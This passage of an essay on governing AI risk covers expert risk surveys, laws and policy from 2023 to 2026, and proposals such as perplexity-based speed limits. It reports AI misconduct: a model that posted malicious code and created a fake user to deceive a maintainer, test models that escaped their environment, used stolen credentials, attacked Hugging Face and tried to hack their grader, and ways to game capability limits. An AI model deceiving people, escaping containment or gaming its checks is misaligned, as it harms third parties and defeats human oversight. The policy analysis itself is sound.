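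These figures are less alarming than they sound, because a catastrophe could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is about what Hurricane Katrina cost. An expert who gave a risk a 20 per cent chance may have been thinking of a computer failure that caused losses on that scale.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* separates the two kinds of disaster. In May and June 2026 the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event does happen, the experts saw a one in four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15 per cent by that year. Their estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity were far lower, and depended on how fast AI improves:

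| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An older survey, from 2023, asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given very high figures. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, refused to take part. He thought many of the questions took the danger for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The organisers replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that four different wordings had produced similar answers.

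That reply deals with the wording, but all four versions still asked about something like extinction. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a post on the blog Intelligibberish, describes a University College London survey that let researchers name their own worries through open questions. Few raised the subject. The results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about misinformation.

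The best-known warnings of 2026 came from two people who helped to build the technology. In November, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, warned at the same event of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems "call the shots" and that a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military (Wells, *Driverless*, 2026).

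A week later, speaking as a private citizen, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). His figure is much higher than the median expert's estimates, though a takeover would not necessarily kill a tenth of humanity.

Other prominent researchers think this is close to nonsense. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from below 0.01 per cent (Yann LeCun) to 99.9 per cent (Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, while Hinton argues that it does not bring a desire to help either. Both can be right, in which case the dispute is about which goals AI systems acquire in training and whether anyone can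 check them.

There is some evidence that an AI model may deceive people to finish a task, which is one part of what a takeover would require. Christiano's main example was a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a public software project. When the project's maintainer stood in the way, the model created a fake user to argue that the code was reasonable. The test did no harm, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards.

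AI misuse is a recognised risk because specialists agree on how it causes harm and can already observe some of that harm. Loss of control is only partly recognised. Many specialists think it is possible, but they lack the broad agreement on its mechanism that atmospheric scientists had about CFCs by 1986.

### From ChatGPT to the first laws

In May 2023, Hinton, many other scientists and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. China's binding rules for public chatbots took effect that August, but they mostly concerned what the chatbots could say. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a non-binding declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic,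 harm".

Britain and the United States also set up safety institutes to test new models, and other countries followed. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the American institute test models before release since 2024. The tests depend on the companies' consent. In 2025, Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names and declined to sign the declaration of the AI summit in Paris.

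The EU's AI Act is the most substantial law so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 to regulate particular uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. After ChatGPT was released, lawmakers added duties for makers of general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024. Since August 2025, makers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them or order them to withdraw a model.

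Governments then relaxed the timetable for the original part of the law. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, as The National Law Review reported. For AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had argued that technical standards were not ready. This may be true, but a law proposed in 2021 will not fully apply until 2028.

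American federal policy changed with the president. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Some states passed their own laws. California's governor vetoed a strict bill in 2024, then signed a milder one in September 2025 that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to curb such state laws, although an executive order cannot repeal them.

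In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Like the new panel on antimicrobial resistance, the AI panel can assess evidence but cannot tell a government or company what to do.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Does it coordinate several countries? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chatbot rules, August 2023 | Yes, companies that offer public services in China | No |
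| Bletchley declaration, November 2023 | No | Yes, 28 countries and the EU |
| EU AI Act, August 2024 | Yes, companies that sell in the EU | Yes, 27 countries |
| Council of Europe treaty on AI, opened September 2024 | Only governments that ratify it | Yes |
| UN scientific panel, August 2025 | No | Yes, for assessing evidence |
| California law, September 2025 | Yes, large developers | No |
| US order on access before release, June 2026 | Federal agencies, but not companies | No |
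| US export-control order, June 2026 | Yes, one company for less than three weeks | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | No, it has not become law | No |

Only the EU's law clearly combines binding duties for companies with coordination between governments. The Council of Europe treaty exempts national security and gives governments considerable freedom in how they apply it to private companies.

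If wide agreement that serious harm is possible dates from the Bletchley declaration of 2023, the first binding measures came almost at once. Like an early penicillin law, they left out much of the danger. In the United States, official documents rarely mention the risk that worries Christiano most, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. For *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, orders and other papers from January 2020 to January 2026. Only 38 mentioned this risk, and ten described detailed measures against it. An AI model classified the documents, so the counts may be slightly off.

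### A jump in capability: April to July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to let them secure their software first. The announcement served as a warning about the risks of AI hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, later found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but it was less clear how much better it was at finding them.

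The American government was hesitant at first. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump delayed an executive order on advanced AI because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the order required a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework for companies to give the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. A leaked earlier draft had allowed ninety days.

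The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Department of Commerce used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from two models Anthropic had just released, Mythos 5 and its version for the general public, Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, foreign employees who had helped to build the models. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that Anthropic had to shut off both models worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality. Lawfare notes that no government had previously enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

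Nobody outside the government seems to know exactly why it acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to a report from Amazon that someone could bypass the model's safeguards. Others told the Council on Foreign Relations' writers that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without permission. The motive may also have been political, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military use of its models.

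The department soon reversed the policy. Tech Policy Press reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place". He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that such volatility undermines cooperation with other countries. Allies would probably find it hard to join a policy that excluded their citizens without warning and ended eighteen days later.

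Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received approval for a wide release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, says this is effectively licensing. The Center is a liberal think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main products can hardly treat the government's next request as optional. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the written framework was still secret in October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

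The June executive order, issued about two months after the Mythos announcement, is reasonable evidence that governments can respond to a jump in capability without waiting for a disaster. It also demanded little and extended an existing practice, much as the nuclear notification treaty did after Chernobyl. The export-control order is much weaker evidence, because its cause is disputed and officials had the power to stop a release but no agreed test for deciding when a model was too dangerous.

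Forecasters did not expect governments to do even this much so soon. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed two days before the export-control order. The order did not count as such a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models. The institute is considering whether later events, such as the limits on GPT-5.6, count.

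Congress has so far only proposed bills. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with the "precursor" traits it lists, pause advanced development, and create a new federal department. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill would make AI systems already in use illegal. Casar has since given priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Members have also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the Center for American Progress considers early attempts to give the government clearer powers.

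### How fast laws and models change

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate AI models' "time horizon" for METR, a non-profit that tests AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours if the answers are easy to check.

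Laws take longer. Hung and colleagues found several federal provisions on AI that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. The slowest took 664 days, or nearly 22 months. At the current rate measured by METR, the time horizon would grow about 67-fold in that period. If the best model could handle a 27-hour task when a member of Congress proposed a bill, the best model when the bill became law could handle a task of about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

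This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, and both halves of the comparison have problems. The provision that took 664 days concerned a research fellowship in flood forecasting. Another, on AI training for officials who buy goods for the government, took 445 days. Nobody had much reason to hurry or oppose either one. A law on the most advanced models could pass faster in an emergency or take far longer if companies opposed it.

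The time horizon is also a poor measure of danger. Models remain weaker at work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. But progress may be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports another METR study, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's own contribution to research.

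Some legislatures act much faster than others. California's 2025 law took less than nine months from introduction to signature, although an earlier attempt by its supporters had failed. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The EU has now postponed its rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months. At the current rate, the time horizon would grow about 22-fold in that period.

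A law does not have to be rewritten every time AI models change. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten its limits without negotiating a new treaty, and the AI Act similarly lets the Commission update the computing-power threshold for treating a model as especially risky. Governments can also act quickly under existing laws, as the Commerce Department did three days after Anthropic released its models. But the department had no settled standard to apply, and writing one takes longer, partly because of what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma".

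Experts disagree about how soon the danger could arrive. If Christiano's three-year estimate is right, a law that takes 22 months to pass would leave little more than a year to hire inspectors and enforce it, whereas on LeCun's view there is plenty of time.

### Voters and investors

Voters are not the main obstacle to government action on AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. They may be worried more about jobs or electricity bills than about catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public put the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 at 35 per cent, while experts put it at 62 per cent.

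People have acted most readily on data centres, the part of AI they can see. In November 2026 American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Opponents complained mostly about utility bills, water and air pollution. Such votes may slow construction, but they do not require developers to test models before release.

AI companies have much more at stake than the makers of CFCs did. Investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market in November 2026. By October, five large technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, much of it on data centres. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study thought that developers and governments bore most of the responsibility for reducing the risks, and that users and the general public were the most exposed to them. Antibiotics stayed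 in animal feed partly because the people who profited from them were also not the ones who suffered the harm.

The companies do not all want the same thing, however. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview before any government told it to, and a company might accept a strict rule if it also bound competitors, as Swedish farmers accepted a ban on antibiotic growth promoters. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but admits that few people share his view.

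A pause by two American companies would not stop other companies or China. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated competition between developers or states as severe a risk as dangerous capabilities. American officials have noticed the problem, since 251 of the 684 documents in Hung and colleagues' study mention it, but only 41 describe in any detail what to do about it.

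## AI: arguments for acting now, waiting, or setting triggers

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new inventions. People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Antibiotics in British animal feed followed this pattern. In 1953 the government could easily have kept medicated feed off the market because farmers were still wary of it, but nobody could show that it harmed patients. By 1969 the harm was much clearer, but farmers had come to rely on the feed.

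Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices they could easily correct, which is good advice for rules as well as technologies. He did not conclude that governments should always act early.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) restates the problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may have no protection when the harm comes. Collingridge worried mostly about dependence that builds up over years. AI capabilities can also jump from one model to the next, so governments might not have good evidence of a danger until it causes harm.

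### The case for waiting

Early rules may aim at the wrong target. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants to slow AI down, but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or attack computers in any serious way. He compares studying them to make later models safe to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology, and concludes that the extra time would have been largely wasted.

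The way companies build models has also changed. A regulator in 2023 would probably have looked at pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning, a second stage that rewards the model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. A limit on pretraining would have treated them alike because they predicted text about equally well.

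Rules can also protect large companies from competition. Suppose a compulsory audit costs £5 million per model. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company that earns £10 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns £10 million. Legislators can exempt models that were cheap to train, which spares most small companies but not a new competitor trying to build its first large model.

Slowing AI would delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He heads an AI company, so he has reason to be optimistic about its product. But if he is even partly right, a year's delay would also lead to deaths, and nobody could name the victims.

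*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes several people who want stronger evidence before governments act. Members of Congress from California opposed the state's 2024 AI bill because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to find out first how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers took a more moderate position, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is hard to reverse or commits a government heavily. This position is the easiest to defend, because it lets governments take small, reversible measures in the meantime.

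### What waiting is worth

Postponing a decision can save money if a government can learn more before it acts. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents a disaster that would cost 100, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the danger is real. A government that acts now pays 10 whether or not the danger is real. One that waits learns the truth first and pays 10 only if the danger is real. If late action always worked, waiting would cost 30 per cent of 10, or 3 on average, which is 7 less than acting now.

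But late action can fail. If it works with probability *q*, the average cost of waiting is

0.3 × [10 + (1 − *q*) × 100] = 33 − 30*q*

This is less than 10 only if *q* is above 23/30, or about 77 per cent. If late action works 90 per cent of the time, waiting costs 6 on average. If it works half the time, waiting costs 18. The required percentage changes with the other numbers, all of which are invented:

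| Chance the danger is real | Cost of the disaster | Cost of the precaution | Waiting is cheaper if late action works more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 10 | 77% of the time |
| 20% | 100 | 10 | 60% |
| 50% | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 53% |
| 30% | 1,000 | 10 | 98% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 10 | 81% |

The last row matters for AI, because someone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely may still have good reason to act early if it would be bad enough. But at LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01 per cent, the expected loss from a disaster that costs 1,000 is less than 0.1, so a precaution that costs 10 is not worth taking at any time.

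The calculation so far assumes that early action always works, which its critics doubt. If early rules have a one in five chance of missing the real danger, the average cost of acting now rises from 10 to 16. This makes the case for waiting much stronger, because late action then needs to work only 57 per cent of the time for waiting to do as well.

It also assumes that the truth becomes known in time. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it does, and an 80 per cent chance that the response then works. Although both numbers sound high, the expected loss from waiting is then about 11, slightly more than from acting at once.

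An AI company might hope to wait until just before its models become dangerous and then pause to make them safe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes an objection to this plan from the philosopher Toby Ord. The atomic bomb project at Los Alamos had extremely tight security, yet Soviet spies obtained its main ideas. If secrets leak from an AI company at a similar rate, its rivals will be close behind, and the company will have very little time to work on safety before one of them overtakes it.

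### Evidence that companies keep to themselves

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is essential but point out that AI companies control much of it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could learn little from it. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a system can work well until it fails. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

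Some writers on AI policy distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and a lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models or report serious incidents. A lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce evidence. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient would be a substantive rule and a labelling requirement would be a process rule.

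Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections, and documents describing how to shut a model down. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine. Britain and the United States had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI. California has since adopted a few of the others.

Disclosure is a low-cost third option in the calculation above. Suppose it costs 1 and raises the chance that late action works from 60 to 85 per cent. The average cost of waiting, including disclosure, then falls from 15 to 8.5, which is less than the cost of acting now. Britain's missing asbestos statistics and Denmark's monitoring of resistance on farms both support this reasoning.

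Casper and colleagues call the burden of registering a model "practically negligible", which seems right. An outside assessment takes more time, and its quality depends on the assessors and the access they get. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules later, but answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded people. Governments may also ignore the information, as Britain largely did for decades after Richard Doll's study of asbestos and lung cancer.

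They argue from history that demands for more evidence have often served to delay regulation. They print three quotations with the topic removed and invite readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another comes from the California members' letter about AI, and the third from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. They also found that five of the seventeen researchers whose article called for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the article did not disclose.

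The quotations sound alike, but the same sentence can be reasonable or evasive depending on what people already know. By 1965 doctors had been publishing large studies of smokers for fifteen years, and the US Surgeon General had concluded that men who smoked were about ten times as likely as nonsmokers to develop lung cancer. Nobody had comparable evidence in 2024 that advanced AI would kill large numbers of people. Raphael Braude's demand for proof about animal feed also became less reasonable as evidence accumulated. The historical examples also include only dangers that proved real, and leave out cases such as saccharin, where people who asked for better evidence were right.

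AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that their leaders have publicly warned about the dangers of their products, whereas cigarette makers publicly denied a danger that their own scientists had confirmed. The two industries are more alike in what happens inside the companies. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, relays a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees told executives the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Marcus is a persistent critic of the company, but the newspaper had seen the messages.

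### An AI warning shot

In July 2026, some of those models caused the clearest warning shot so far while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit flaws in software. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the models broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew that another company's models were responsible. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had used stolen credentials, apparently to get information that would help them complete the test.

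Although the damage was small, Amodei was alarmed by how the AI agents behaved as a group. They attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, and some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

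People who count on warning shots expect an event like this to make the danger believable while there is still time to act. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares told Ortutay and colleagues that the world should take it as a warning "to not make them smarter". Muncaster reported in *OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot.

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) rejects the conclusion that the event's main lesson is that AI went rogue, and argues that self-serving hype pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. An AI company can indeed benefit from describing a failure of its own security as a sign of how powerful its models are. But poor security and dangerous behaviour can both be part of the explanation, since the test environment should have contained the models and the models should not have attacked someone else's servers when it failed.

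The response over the next four and a half months was real but voluntary. Amodei proposed slowing the pace of development. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting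 AI incidents.

As after Chernobyl, people first agreed to the measures that required little of them. It is too early to say that the warning failed, and some of these measures might have been adopted without it. But people who already worried about AI seem to have responded most, as studies of focusing events would predict.

The bombing of Hiroshima, a much larger shock, did not guarantee lasting control of nuclear weapons either. Hatz cites research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the few years after the bombing when great powers seriously discussed the radical idea of handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The best-known version, the American Baruch Plan, failed amid Cold War tension and excessive secrecy.

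For a warning shot to be enough, it has to come before the disaster, persuade the right people, and leave them time to act. If the chances of these three things are 80, 60 and 70 per cent, the chance of all three is about a third, far below the 77 per cent needed to make waiting worthwhile in the first example.

### Promises to act at a threshold

A trigger commitment is meant to avoid the evidence dilemma by settling the response before the evidence arrives. For AI, it usually depends on a capability threshold. A company might promise that if tests show a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until stated safeguards are in place. Someone who doubts that models will ever be that capable can accept the promise, because they would never expect it to delay a release.

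Triggers that companies set for themselves sometimes work. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed one of the company's own thresholds for helping people make weapons. But a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result can also decide that the threshold has not been crossed. DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, then maintained for years that the evidence was insufficient.

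Competition gives AI companies a reason to drop safety commitments just when they begin to matter. OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, but if every company reserves the same right, they could all lower their safeguards to match the least careful company.

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits that all the leading companies would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there are also reasons to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one.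 Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the principle of shared limits, but it is a fair criticism of a proposal that doesn't specify a number for them.

For the measure, they suggested perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities the model gave to each of the *n* words that actually came next, then

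perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Under Pachocki's plan, companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gave two words in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

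Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI's proposal on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own scores, of a kind that companies rarely share. But he saw three drawbacks, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes in some detail in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026).

The measure doesn't capture what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 for general capability, against o3's 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first. Companies could also make their scores look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where Kaplan thinks the risk of unintended behaviour is greater. Anthropic uses thousands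 of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but Pachocki had already named advances outside pretraining as a weakness of his own plan. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes one way a company could cheat. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would give some words a probability of zero, and one zero in the formula above makes the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice that trick, but others are subtler, and in some cases it would be unclear whether a change in training counted as cheating.

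In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 per cent as fast as it did among the best downloadable models overall, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov says it is far from certain that this holds for the leading companies. If it does, a limit could at most roughly halve the pace, which would still help a legislature that needs 22 months to pass a law.

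Research can also continue under a limit, so capability can jump once the limit no longer holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's capability would normally rise from 100 to 120 in a year. A limit holds it at 100, but researchers meanwhile discover methods that would add 15 points. When the limit ends or a company breaks it, capability could jump to 115 within weeks, and spies may steal the methods before then. Larsen and colleagues therefore also want to limit research into better training methods. They still think Pachocki's proposal would help as it stands if an independent body judged compliance, because companies could start with an imperfect standard and amend it, as members of the Montreal Protocol did.

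Players in the climate experiments cooperated when they knew the exact threshold for disaster, but no one has identified a perplexity score at which AI becomes dangerous. A company that goes slightly past an agreed limit will therefore probably see no harm result, and its competitors will know this.

Amodei wants the judges to be outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun giving evaluators this access voluntarily. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed requiring it by law, along with testing and speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian governments might then build advanced AI first.

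Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and the United States to seek an international agreement. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown in the United States alone cannot be enough. If that estimate is right, the trigger has already been reached and setting more thresholds would only cause delay. If one or two extra years would be enough, as Amodei hopes, national limits could be largely sufficient. Neither Lifland nor Amodei has shown how long the research will take. Any international deal would also have to look fair to China. Hatz's review cites Boudreaux's conclusion that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to cooperate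 with China while still restricting its access to advanced chips.

### How far AI resembles antibiotics

Hatz reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and concludes that comparing very different cases can still be useful, because it can show that a policy would not transfer. The same applies to comparing AI with antibiotics. The two cases are most alike in the gap between who profits and who bears the risk, and in the hope that a technical solution will be found. AI companies plan to use AI to speed up AI safety research, much as doctors in the 1950s relied on chemists for new drugs. This may work, but merely expecting it to work can weaken the case for restraint.

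Stewart pointed out in 2023 that feedback was much better for antibiotics than for AI. AI researchers have more evidence now, because models have begun to misbehave in ways that people can study. But nobody can safely observe the event researchers fear most, and a model that behaves well in a test may not do so when it is more capable.

Governments also had far more time to respond to antibiotic resistance. It rose quickly in some hospitals but took decades to spread through the world, so a country that failed to act in 1950 could still act in 1970. Amodei is worried about the next six to twelve months, which is perhaps long enough to pass one law. Delay did harm with antibiotics, and a similar delay with AI could leave governments without a second chance to act.

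Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, which makes AI easier to govern. In this respect it is closer to CFCs than to antibiotics. The advantage may not last, because costs fall and methods leak, and a treaty would have to cover Chinese companies as well as American ones.

Some harms are easier to reverse than others. Antibiotic resistance sometimes falls when people stop using a drug, as it did in Danish chickens, and a patient whose first antibiotic fails can often take another. People can also repair much of the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack. But a takeover of the kind Christiano describes would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, so the long, slow history of antibiotic resistance makes late action on AI look safer than it would be. Companies can switch off models that run on their own computers, as Anthropic did within hours in June 2026, but nobody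 can recall a model that people have already downloaded.
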